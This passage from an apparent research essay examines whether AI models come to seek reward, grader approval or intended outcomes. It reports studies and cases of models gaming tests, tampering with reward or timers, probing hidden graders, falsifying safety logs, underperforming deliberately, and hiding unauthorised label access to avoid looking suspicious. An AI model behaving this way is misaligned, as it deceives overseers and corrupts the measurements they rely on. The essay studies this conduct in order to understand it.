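*Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer's essay from the same year, restates part of this from the model's point of view by asking the reader to pretend that the model is conscious. The model wakes up with no memories, takes a series of actions and falls unconscious. When it wakes again, it still has no memories, but it is slightly more inclined towards some actions than before. It never sees a number. If Ringer is right, there is no copy of the score in the agent's context during ordinary policy-gradient training, and an agent cannot learn to like a signal it never observes.

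Readers of *Models Don't "Get Reward"* pointed out that many algorithms also train a value function, a network that learns directly from reward to predict it and often shares weights with the policy. Ringer maintained that in the common algorithms the policy still observes only its environment, but noted one exception, Decision Transformers, which are models that take reward as an explicit input. One reader also objected that the dog's brain never gets the biscuit either. The brain gets a signal from the tongue and nose that changes it, much as gradient descent changes a network. That is a fair criticism of the analogy, though the dog does taste something and can remember it the next day.

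A note Turner added in 2023 restricts his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the world to plan with. He also expects intelligent agents to have some weaker values related to reward, as people do. In a footnote he guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure. This is almost the choice that defines a reward optimizer. Turner can reply that pleasure is probably not the same thing as the brain's reward signal, and that people's hedonism is usually weak, but the footnote still makes the human analogy less helpful to him than it first appears.

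### What Turner changed his mind about

By 2025, language models were often cheating on coding tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted him. He answered in a later essay that the word "reward" had caused another confusion. Dario Amodei and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had used "reward hacking" for two kinds of behaviour. One is specification gaming, such as writing the expected test answers into the program. The other is reward optimisation, in which the agent tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible value, or by searching for the input that its particular reward model scores highest. Turner's 2022 claim was about reward optimisation, and he thinks researchers have observed almost only specification gaming.

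The distinction is useful, but it is easier to define than to apply to a transcript. An agent that hard-codes test answers has gamed the specification, and it may have done so to make the number go up. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasises this point. If a single motive to get reward drives the cheating, a more capable agent with that motive should find new ways to get reward as they become available. If the cheating is a collection of narrow habits that were rewarded in training, the agent probably won't be so inventive.

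Turner accepts that nobody yet knows how to test reliably why a model did something, and that there is no experimental data on reward optimisation that doesn't involve tampering. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely for doing well, repeating how AIs talk in its training data, pursuing some further goal, or expressing a real desire for reward. His statement that the observed cases are "basically pure specification gaming" is therefore too confident. The evidence supports the narrower claim that models rarely tamper.

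Some cases are also hard to classify. In the discussion of the later essay, one reader brought up a model that had to minimise a function's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. This looks like hacking a stored number. Another reader saw the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera. On that view, the model faked a measurement and left the reward itself alone.

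Turner does withdraw one argument. In 2022 he reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent began pursuing it early in training, when it wouldn't yet know about reward. People, for example, come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. He now says he hadn't fully appreciated that language models are already "literate" when reinforcement learning begins. They can think about reward from the first update, so training can reinforce those thoughts.

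For this reason he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He also thinks it would be fairly easy to produce on purpose, perhaps just by telling a model to prioritise reward. He thinks models may have absorbed the stereotype that smart AIs are always after reward, and may come to act it out. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously turn a model into a reward optimiser, and he has published criteria for a result that would prove him wrong.

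The retraction weakens the original essay's argument. The rubbish robot leaves the button alone because all its training happened before it understood what the button was, whereas a language model may understand this from the start of training. It is still important that we can't infer that an agent wants reward just because reward trained it. But whether language models come to want reward is now an empirical question.

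### Attempts to observe tampering

Turner relies on the experiment in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). The researchers trained a Claude model on a series of tasks it could cheat at, starting with telling users what they wanted to hear about politics and moving on to altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then let it edit a mock-up of its own training code, including the reward function, to see whether the milder cheating would generalise. By Turner's count, the model modified the reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the function was obviously broken.

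Turner takes this as support for his view, and it counts against the idea that a model trained to cheat will tamper with the number whenever it can. But the result is over two years old and concerns a much weaker model than today's. A low rate also has other possible explanations, if different motives can lead to the same restraint as well as the same cheating, as Turner says of cheating. A model might care about its score but not think of editing the code, or it might regard the edit as a violation that would lose it more than it gained.

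*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tests the difference between copies of the score much more directly. David Africa and Hans Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the model graded its own answer, and that grade became the reward. In another, the model graded itself in the same way, but the reward came from an external score. In terms of the calendar example, the self-grade was the optimiser's copy in the first condition and only a number in the context in the second.

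When the self-grade set the reward, Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With external scoring and no self-grade, both ended at about 0.20. The gap between self-grade and accuracy on summaries was about 0.92 when the grade counted toward reward and 0.55 when it didn't. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the models hardly inflated their grades when the grades didn't count. So much of the inflation on summaries was ordinary overconfidence, and making the grade count added the rest.

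Africa and Ting also prove that if a manipulating action is always available and always yields a reward of 1, while honest work yields at most some lower amount r, the optimal policy manipulates. However heavily the agent discounts the future, manipulating is better by at least 1 − r, which is 0.8 when honest work is capped at 0.2. They say their results confirm this prediction, and the results do confirm that training reinforces manipulation of the copy that the optimiser uses. But the results are weak evidence of what the models want, since the updates make high grades more frequent whether or not the model has any idea where its grade goes. A policy that had only learned to type a high number would produce the same curves. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn this habit and still do the task.

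Some agents improve themselves by rewriting their harness, the code that gives a model tools and runs and checks its work. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that such an agent keeps its modified code from one iteration to the next, so a change that corrupts the measurement can persist and build up. It therefore audits successive code changes, whereas earlier benchmarks tested whether an agent cheated on a given task.

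Agents that improve by changing their harness complicate the claim that only the optimiser's copy matters, because there may be no weight update for a score to feed into. The number that matters is then the one used to decide whether to keep a new version of the code, and it may well come from code that the agent is allowed to edit.

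## The grader's verdict

A pupil who wants an A usually wants the teacher to think the essay deserves one, and doesn't much care about the spreadsheet that holds the mark. A trained model could similarly aim for whatever its grader scores highly, wherever the training system stores the result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research counts such a model as a reward-seeker, along with one that aims for a high value of the reward variable itself. He places "the score the reward-model would assign" extremely close to that variable and just upstream of it, since the grader's verdict determines the variable's value, which then causes the training update.

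The definition of reward-seeking in the first section comes from a July 2026 paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It also depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses "grader" broadly, for the reward model that scores training, an evaluation grader, or a monitor that watches the model after release. An evaluation grader or a monitor normally changes no weights, but for brevity the paper says that it "rewards" behaviour too. So "reward" here doesn't have to cause reinforcement, and comes close to meaning approval by an overseer.

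Their definition also allows for degrees of reward-seeking, and for models that seek reward only in some contexts. A model might follow rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary chat but reason about graders when an agentic task resembles the ones it trained on.

### How a verdict differs from a number

When the crashing calendar attempt overwrites the optimiser's copy of its score with a 10, the grader's verdict stays the same. The program still fails five tests, and the reward model still gives the code 0.2. An agent seeking a good verdict gains nothing from the edit. It would gain from finding out what the hidden tests check and writing code that handles only those cases, or from adding comments that tend to raise the reward model's score.

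This prediction fits the behaviour Turner describes, in which models often cheat on coding tasks but rarely touch the reward itself. The behaviour isn't strong evidence for the prediction, though, because Turner explains it without assuming the models have any such target.

The difference becomes less clear if the agent can replace the grader. Suppose it could swap the reward model for one that gives every answer a 1. An agent that wants a high score from the current reward model gains nothing from the swap, since that model would still give the calendar 0.2. It resembles the current-RF agents of Everitt and colleagues, which evaluate every plan with the current reward function. An agent that wants a high score from whichever grader is running when the episode ends would make the swap. "The score the reward model would assign" can describe what either agent wants.

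A verdict-seeker may also turn down a high score. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that wanted only a high score would have submitted the perfect solution. This model seems to have cared what a second, more suspicious judge would think, though it may simply have wanted to avoid the consequences of being caught.

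### Why training might favour the verdict

Language models already know about graders when reinforcement learning begins. Højmark and colleagues argue that any capable model has good reason to represent its user, its developer and its grader, because it talks to the user, the developer shapes it and the grader assigns its reward. They expect these concepts to become sharper as models improve. The address of a stored number is much less natural to learn about, since it is a detail of one company's software.

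The model can also infer a lot about the grader from the task. A request to fix a February bug without breaking existing features strongly suggests a test suite. A maths problem with a whole-number answer suggests an answer key, and a request for a polite email suggests a judge with a list of criteria. The model can make these guesses without access to any part of the training system.

The main reason to expect training to reinforce these guesses is that they raise scores on many tasks. A habit of wrapping code in error handling might raise scores on the calendar task but wouldn't help with the maths problem or the email. Working out what the grader will check, and supplying it, helps with all three. Redwood Research argues that training may favour a single goal like this because updates reinforce a widely applicable pattern of thought in more circumstances, and perhaps also because one goal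 is simpler than a large collection of habits.

However, "do what the developers meant" is also a single goal that applies to every task. Seeking the verdict has an advantage over this goal only where graders and developers disagree, as they did over the calendar. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that, in training generally, an update pushes directly against the intended action when the grader's judgement departs from the developer's intent. The case for verdict-seeking is therefore strongest where graders least reliably reflect what developers want.

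A second difficulty is that a model needs to think about its grader only if what the grader rewards varies. If a reward model always likes a confident summary at the end, the model can learn to write one every time without ever representing the reward model. This is why Højmark and colleagues measure how far behaviour depends causally on beliefs about the grader. In their example, a reward-seeker that thinks its reward depends on certain unit tests may go to great lengths to pass them, and will redirect its effort if a cue convinces it that those tests no longer count. A model that had only learned a habit of passing those tests would keep trying to pass them.

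### Exploiting biases it had only read about

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built a language model whose behaviour followed its beliefs about graders. They first trained it on synthetic documents about errors that reward models make when they score answers, then trained it to exploit some of those errors but not others. The model also exploited errors that the second stage had never reinforced.

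Suppose the documents describe reward models as overrating answers with footnotes and code with long variable names, and training reinforces only the footnotes. Learning to write footnotes shouldn't by itself make variable names longer. The belief that reward models overrate both connects the two. The result therefore suggests that the model had learned something general, such as "do what reward models score highly", and not only a list of tricks. The behavior also doesn't look like a misguided attempt to help users, because the documents presented these high scores as errors.

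In this experiment, the model targeted the general preferences of reward models, as described in documents it had read, rather than the verdict of any particular grader. A real reward model might not have had those preferences.

The result also doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because Marks and colleagues deliberately trained one to test whether auditors would discover its hidden objective. Another weakness of experiments with synthetic documents is that if the documents show AI models adopting a habit, a model trained on them may copy it regardless of what it has learned about graders' preferences. To avoid this, Højmark and colleagues used documents that describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models respond.

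### Reasoning about graders during training

Most of the evidence from ordinary training comes from what models write while they reason. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published by OpenAI, uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in front of it. The word comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model's reasoning can count as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the oversight or doesn't know whether it is in training, in a test or in deployment.

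They studied OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that this might be an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. In one test, the model metagamed increasingly often while its reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

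Incentives also mattered. In one test, OpenAI told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. Over training, the model reasoned more and more about the evaluation. This increase did not occur in a second version of the test, where a score below the threshold would block deployment.

The table compares the late checkpoint with the version of o3 that OpenAI released after further training, including alignment training. In the first test, the model faces an impossible coding job and may falsely claim to have finished it. The second test is the version where a high score blocks deployment. In the third, the model is under pressure to falsify safety logs.

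| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Log falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Alignment training didn't remove the reasoning everywhere. Even the good result on log falsification is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or may have learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight, and OpenAI doesn't yet know which. In actual use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. OpenAI warns against comparing rates between models.

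A model can think about a verdict without aiming at it. In one test, the model has to give a safety board a copy of its private survey answers. As training went on, it considered more and more hypotheses about what the environment rewarded, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Højmark and colleagues add that a metagaming model might reason about its overseers and then ignore them in favour of other values.

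Their own tests put the grader in conflict with someone else, which links the model's reasoning more closely to its choice. Two checkpoints from the o3 run reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in some transcripts, the model acted for the grader without mentioning one.

Other companies' models show similar signs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Opus 4.8, reports that the model tends to reason about how graders will treat its outputs, though the company judges the effects on behaviour to be "only modest". According to Højmark and colleagues, snapshots from early in the model's training guessed at what a hypothetical grader would check and tailored their output to it. A monitor that reads the network's internal activity also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes,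 even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

The most direct evidence comes from Claude Fable 5, which shares its weights with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that grader awareness increases during training and is lower in deployment settings. Anthropic's researchers also used steering to suppress the model's internal representation of the grader while it worked. Højmark and colleagues report that this changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model was using the representation to earn its scores. This does not show that the verdict was its target, since a student who knows the marking scheme will score better even if they mainly want to understand the subject.

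### Which grader?

"The grader" could be the one that actually scores the episode, a typical grader from training, or one that the model imagines. In the repository from the first section, a faulty test expects February 2100 to have 29 days. An agent that wants to pass the actual test suite will open the test file and return 29. An agent that has only a general idea of what test suites accept, and doesn't look, will return 28, because most tests follow the Gregorian calendar. An agent that imagines a careful reviewer behind the tests may also return 28 and add a note about the faulty test. An agent that just wanted working software would produce the same output.

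Some models do look for the actual grader. Intermediate o3 checkpoints opened grading scripts or searched for them in up to a third of samples on the tests that Højmark and colleagues designed. In one transcript, the model added an unrelated string-parsing pattern to its code because a hidden grader file in its workspace checked for one. Højmark and colleagues also cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests.

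More often the model has to guess, sometimes elaborately. In one of OpenAI's transcripts, o3 speculates that a language model may be scoring how believable its answer is, and that the training environment may check for certain keywords. It uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and later in training increasingly uses words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight that the scenario never mentions. The guess can also be wrong. A model may correctly recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but conclude that the test rewards following them.

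Højmark and colleagues set such mistakes aside because any model can misjudge its target and further training usually corrects the error. This is reasonable for training, where only the actual grader's score reaches the optimiser and a bad guess lowers the reward. After release there may be no score to correct the guess, so the model's idea of a grader can matter more than any real grader.

The choice of grader also affects which models look like reward-seekers. Højmark and colleagues asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model returned 4. In another transcript, a model decided to side with users because it expected the graders to reward that. Others treated a grader's stated preference as a trap. A researcher who counts how often models obey the stated grader would identify the o3 checkpoint as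 a reward-seeker but miss the model that sided with users, though both were trying to please a grader. Partly for this reason, the researchers instil beliefs through training documents instead of stating them in the prompt.

### A helper with the wrong idea of what users want

Much of this behaviour has another possible explanation. Redwood Research describes an AI that sees itself as a helpful assistant and tries to follow instructions as the user intends, but has come to believe through training that users want whatever scores well. Such a model would behave mostly like a reward-seeker. The belief isn't absurd, because developers train many reward models on people's ratings, so a high score is some evidence of what people like.

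If the mistaken helper learned that the user dislikes the high-scoring answer, it would have a reason to stop giving it, and Redwood Research suspects that convincing it of this might make it more inclined to behave better. A model that seeks the verdict itself would have no reason to stop unless it thought the grader would now judge the answer differently.

Højmark and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in their preliminary experiments. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law favoured list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. It was still trying to please the leadership, but it had applied a belief about one authority to another. A model that learns what a grader rewards could likewise infer that users want the same thing,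 and change its behaviour purely to help them. The researchers' main method, Contrastive SDF, therefore trains models on documents in which the grader and another authority want opposite things.

The odd-number transcript is hard to explain as an attempt to help, because the user had said exactly what they wanted. The model that obtained the labels and then made its own answer worse is even harder to explain this way, because a model that thought its user would welcome the labels would have had no reason to hide them.

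## The outcomes that reward was meant to track

A model that spoils its own answer to avoid suspicion is probably thinking about a judge. Most good scores don't need that explanation, because an agent can also earn them by wanting what the score rewards. Turner's robot, which cares about putting rubbish in bins and has no interest in the button, is one example. Carlsmith (2023) calls such an agent a "training saint" in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might fake good motives during training. He compares two engineers, one who tries to make good widgets and one who tries to get good performance reviews. As long as the reviews are accurate, both make the same widgets and get the same reviews.

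### Coins, gold and the coin counter

A saint pursues the specified goal, Carlsmith's term for whatever the reward process rewards when nobody tampers with it. In his example, an AI earns reward for collecting gold coins, so that is the specified goal. The process counts the coins, turns the count into a reward and updates the weights. An agent that wants gold objects of any sort would earn the same reward as one that wants gold coins, because coins are the only gold things in training. So would an agent that wants the coin counter to show a high number.

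Carlsmith identifies the specified goal by holding the reward process fixed, supposing that nobody interferes with it, and varying the rest of the world. One variation adds gold cupcakes that are much easier to reach than the coins, while the process still rewards only coins. The table also includes a level in which the agent can reach the counter.

| Level | Wants gold coins | Wants gold objects | Wants a high count |
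|---|---|---|---|
| Coins are the only gold | Collects coins | Collects coins | Collects coins |
| Gold cupcakes are easier to reach | Collects coins | Collects cupcakes and earns little | Collects coins |
| The agent can turn up the counter by hand | Collects coins | Collects coins | Turns up the counter |

The cupcake level identifies the agent that wants gold objects, whose goal matched the training levels by accident, much as "go right" did in CoinRun. But the agent that wants a high count does as well on that level as the saint, because without tampering it can only raise the count by collecting coins. Only the last level distinguishes these two, and it breaks the condition that nobody interferes. Carlsmith also admits that it is hard to rule out agents with quite unrelated goals, which might collect coins only because they expect that low reward would change their goals.

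There is a reasonable case for expecting saints. Developers can include levels like the cupcake one in training, which should weed out many goals that diverge from reward. The goal of getting coins survives this training, and an agent with that goal doesn't have to think about counters.

Real reward processes make mistakes, and Carlsmith's definition makes those mistakes part of the specified goal. If the counter also counts brass coins, the untampered process rewards brass coins, so a perfect saint wants them too. After enough errors, the specified goal becomes a long list of exceptions that is much shorter to describe as "whatever the counter counts". Training that rewards every exception would favour the agent that thinks about the counter. A saint that has learned only the sensible part of the list would lose a little reward whenever an exception came up, but it might survive if training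 doesn't correct small losses.

A saint with a badly chosen goal can also look like a reward-seeker. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a boat-racing game whose developers wanted fast laps but gave reward for hitting targets along the course. The boat learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the lap. An agent that simply wanted to hit targets would do the same, so the behavior doesn't show that the boat cared about points. Carlsmith remarks in a footnote that a model that wants coins won't reward-hack, while a model that cares about the reward process will. That is true if the developers really want coins. If they chose the wrong thing to reward, a saint will earn a high score in a way they did not intend.

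### Where the reward process begins

Defining a specified goal requires a boundary between the reward process and the world it evaluates. Carlsmith places the start of the reward process roughly at the sensors, following the breakdown in *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, but concedes that some setups have no clear sensors and that the boundary gets blurry. The coding agent is one of these setups, because it has no camera and no obvious equivalent of the coin counter.

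Suppose the process begins when the test suite runs on the finished code. If we hold the suite fixed, training rewards code that passes those tests, whatever the user asked for. In the repository with the faulty test, a saint would then write code that gives 29 days to February 2100.

Suppose instead that the process begins with the developer who reads each request and writes tests for it. Across many different requests, the process rewards doing what the request asks, apart from the developer's occasional mistakes, so this saint returns 28.

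The process could also begin later, with the program that adds up the passes. The test file then counts as part of the world, as the coins did, and training rewards a high proportion of passes. An agent that deletes the failing test has achieved the specified goal under this boundary, but has tampered with the process under either of the other two.

All three descriptions fit the same training run, and which one we choose depends on what we hold fixed when we vary the world. Carlsmith therefore doubts that "a single, privileged 'specified goal'" would survive much scrutiny. The notion is still useful for comparing agents once people agree on a boundary, but "it just wants what we rewarded" is incomplete without one. People who use human ratings as the reward face the same choice. Carlsmith would say that the specified goal is the helpfulness and honesty that the raters approve of, while Evan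 Hubinger, a safety researcher who commented on his draft, prefers to treat human approval itself as the equivalent of the coins.

### Ends, means and literal scores

Even with an agreed boundary, a reward function can score something other than what its designers wanted. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) introduces this problem to students with the traditional warning of King Midas, who asks for everything he touches to turn to gold. His food and his daughter turn to gold too.

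A less obvious mistake is to reward something that people want only because it leads to something else. Marklund and colleagues imagine Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. The assistant can't tell from this choice whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. If she enjoys them, it should cook more vegetables, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

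They then use a world with three states to show how much damage a small confusion of this sort can do. In the common state nothing good or bad happens. The instrumental state loses the agent 1 point, and the terminal state gives it M points, where M is large. At each step the agent can move or stay. Moving out of the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, so the agent usually waits there for a long time. Moving from the instrumental state leads to the terminal state, and from there the agent returns to the common state. Dental treatment is roughly similar, since appointments are rare and unpleasant but bring relief afterwards.

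If M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends on average 100 steps in the common state, one in the chair and one enjoying the relief. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 points over those 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step. An agent that gets into the chair and stays there earns −1 a step, the worst possible result.

Now suppose the designer, knowing that the chair leads to relief, gives it a reward of +1 instead of −1, only a twentieth of the reward for relief. An agent that always moves earns 1 + 20 = 21 points over 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, but one that stays in the chair earns 1 a step. An agent that maximises this reward therefore keeps the patient in the chair forever. With these numbers, any reward above about 0.2 for the chair has the same effect.

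The general result uses the value of a state, which is the reward to expect from that state onwards, measured against the long-run average. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function conflates reward and value to degree β if, up to shifting and rescaling, it equals

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The chair has a low reward but a high value, since relief comes next. By the formulas in Marklund and colleagues' appendix, the tipping point for M = 20 and ε = 0.01 is at β ≈ 0.061, so a mixture of 93% reward and 7% value is enough to keep the patient in the chair. They prove that however small the degree of conflation, the agent will choose the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

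Common methods of learning a reward from people's choices can produce this mixture. In the standard method, people choose between two short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes they are more likely to choose the clip whose steps have the higher total reward. But people may also prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way and compare single steps from the same starting point, then with unlimited data the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

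In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent was trained to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward model. It had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the reward model scored the climb highly. In another game, Private Eye, the agent paced back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped and missed. The reward model seems to have rewarded almost catching the suspect, which Marklund and colleagues treat as a separate error.

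The paper's theorem covers only the three-state example, and the researchers expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings. Their analysis also assumes that the agent maximises the reward function it is given, so it doesn't establish what the agent on the ladder wanted. That agent may have wanted the top rung or a high score from the reward model, or it may only have had a habit of climbing. But the example does show that "the outcome we rewarded" is a vague description of an agent's aim. It could mean the key, which people wanted, or the top rung, which they valued on the way to the key, or whatever the reward model happened to score highly, such as a near miss.

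### Reward as evidence

These mistakes matter less if the agent treats the reward as evidence, possibly poor evidence, about something else that it cares about. In a forum comment, paul_dfr calls this the "evidential" interpretation of reward. On the "constitutive" interpretation, which he takes to be the textbook one, the agent optimises the signal itself.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) turned the evidential idea into a method for artificial agents. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that the designer has a true reward function in mind but writes down a proxy, probably one that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the proxy how probable each possible true reward is.

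Suppose a designer writes "one point per gold object" for levels where coins are the only gold objects. That proxy would work equally well there whether the designer wanted all gold objects or only coins, so an agent that began by thinking the two equally likely still does. When gold cupcakes appear, it values a coin at 1 and a cupcake at 0.5. It prefers a coin to a cupcake at the same distance, but it will collect cupcakes instead if it can get three in the time it takes to get one coin. Uncertainty alone doesn't stop the agent from collecting cupcakes, so the designer would also have to make it cautious or let it ask what they want.

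The nature of human reward also matters if an AI is meant to learn what people value. Butlin (2021), in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, asks which of the many ways people value things such an AI should learn, and considers human reward functions as one candidate. De Font Reaulx (2026) gives the fullest version of the evidential view, also about people, in *Evidentialism about Reward*. He rejects two simpler accounts of human reward. If reward is the innate signal from things like food and sex, then science and love are only ways of getting more of that signal, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. If reward is the satisfaction of acquired goals, such as proving a theorem, we need to explain how we learned those goals, and learning seems to require already having something to aim at.

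He himself proposes that the signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind estimates and tries to maximise. He compares it to sight. A signal from the retina changes our estimate of how far away something is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the retina. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less, although no new reward signal has arrived. An agent of this kind has no reason to wirehead, because a signal it produced itself is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion that we can discount once we know how it works.

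We can't tell from the learning rule whether an agent wants the reward signal or the outcomes it was meant to track. De Font Reaulx notes that temporal-difference learning, a standard method that adjusts an estimate whenever events turn out better or worse than expected, converges on basic value if the signal is correct on average. The same rule would also work for an agent that wanted the signal itself.

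*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* raises the main objection, which is that no reward can rule out the hypothesis that the designers simply wanted the reward to be sent. In the calendar example, the flawed repair scored 1.3 and the correct one 1.1. An agent can explain this by assuming that the designers wanted high scores, but to believe they wanted a correct calendar, it must also assume that their grader makes mistakes. De Font Reaulx's reply about illusions works only if the agent already believes that value lies in something other than the reward signal. That belief has to come from the agent's prior assumptions, since the rewards can't supply it.

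He also gives a case where his account fails. If basic value is healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar, the agent's estimates will not converge on basic value, however long it learns. The evidential agent can discount a signal only if it has another source of information, such as the label on the doughnut.

The view is harder to apply to language models. The calendar agent never saw its 1.3, so it could not treat that number as evidence, but it can read a failing test. An evidential agent in the repository with the faulty test would take the failure as evidence of what the user wants, weigh it against the written request for the Gregorian calendar, and probably return 28.

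## Human approval or task success: language models trained on feedback

Test suites supply only part of the reward that shapes language models. Developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers, and a rater may like an answer because it is good, because it looks good, or because it was pleasant to read. A model trained this way could end up aiming at good answers or at approval. The two aims earn nearly the same scores when raters are careful and well informed, but raters often aren't.

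### From a rater's choice to a score

A rater usually sees two answers to the same request and picks one. The reward model has to turn many such picks into one number per answer, and developers commonly do this with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it in this form:

P(raters pick A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

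Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' picks as closely as possible.

In the calendar example, the reward model gave 0.4 to the repair with a leap day every fourth year and 0.1 to the fully correct but ugly one. With a gap of 0.3, the model predicts that about 57 raters in 100 would pick the flawed repair, because 1 / (1 + e^−0.3) is about 0.57. A prediction of 75 in 100 would require a gap of about 1.1.

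Only the gap between scores matters, so scores of 10.4 and 10.1 lead to the same prediction as 0.4 and 0.1. The paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes shifting all the scores so that example answers written by people averaged zero. A score of 0.4 is therefore not an amount of approval, and it has meaning only in comparison with the scores of other answers. The scores also don't record why people chose as they did. Someone who liked an answer's tidy layout and someone who checked every century year contribute the same kind of data.

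The kind of answer that wins more votes also does not always get the higher average score. Suppose a user states a false belief, one possible answer agrees with it, and ten others correct it. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections by 60 to 40, but 99 raters in 100 prefer the tenth, which is unusually clear, to agreement. Agreement wins 54% of all these comparisons. However, the gap between its score and each correction's score is the log-odds that raters prefer agreement, which is +0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth. These gaps average about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

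Training then exaggerates whatever the scores favour. In an idealised version, each answer's new probability is its old probability times e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, where β measures how hard training optimises. If the model began by writing the flawed calendar and the correct one equally often, β = 1 would make the flawed one 57% of the total, matching the share of raters who prefer it, and β = 10 would make it 95%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a kind of answer becomes more common exactly when e^(βr) is higher on average for that kind than for the starting model's other answers. In this version, training can't make flattering answers more common if the starting model never writes them.

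### Four targets behind one rating

A model trained on a rater's choices between answers could learn to aim at any of four things connected with those choices. The table shows how an agent could get each one without getting those below it.

| The agent aims at | What it might do |
|---|---|
| The rater's click | Be so kind that the rater picks its code while suspecting that the code is wrong |
| The rater's belief that the answer is good | Write tidy code that works for every date the rater is likely to try |
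| The rater's approval after full inspection | Satisfy someone who reads every line but thinks every fourth year is a leap year |
| An answer that is in fact good | Return 28 days for February 2100 |

In a well-known early case, a network learned to hold a robot hand in front of a ball, so that a human observer thought it was grasping the ball. A second camera would have shown that it wasn't.

The last two rows are hard to distinguish because the difference between them depends on what "full inspection" includes. If the rater may look up the Gregorian rule, then after inspection they would approve exactly the calendars that are correct. For a poem or advice about a quarrel, it isn't clear that a good answer is anything more than one a patient, well-informed person would approve of.

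### Saints, sycophants and pointers

The best-known names for these aims come from Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). She imagines a very rich eight-year-old who must hire an adult to look after the estate and can choose only by a work trial or an interview. The candidates include saints, who want to manage the estate well and care about the child's long-term interests; sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions; and schemers, who have their own plans and want the money and power. An eight-year-old is bad at designing work trials, so a sycophant may well get the job.

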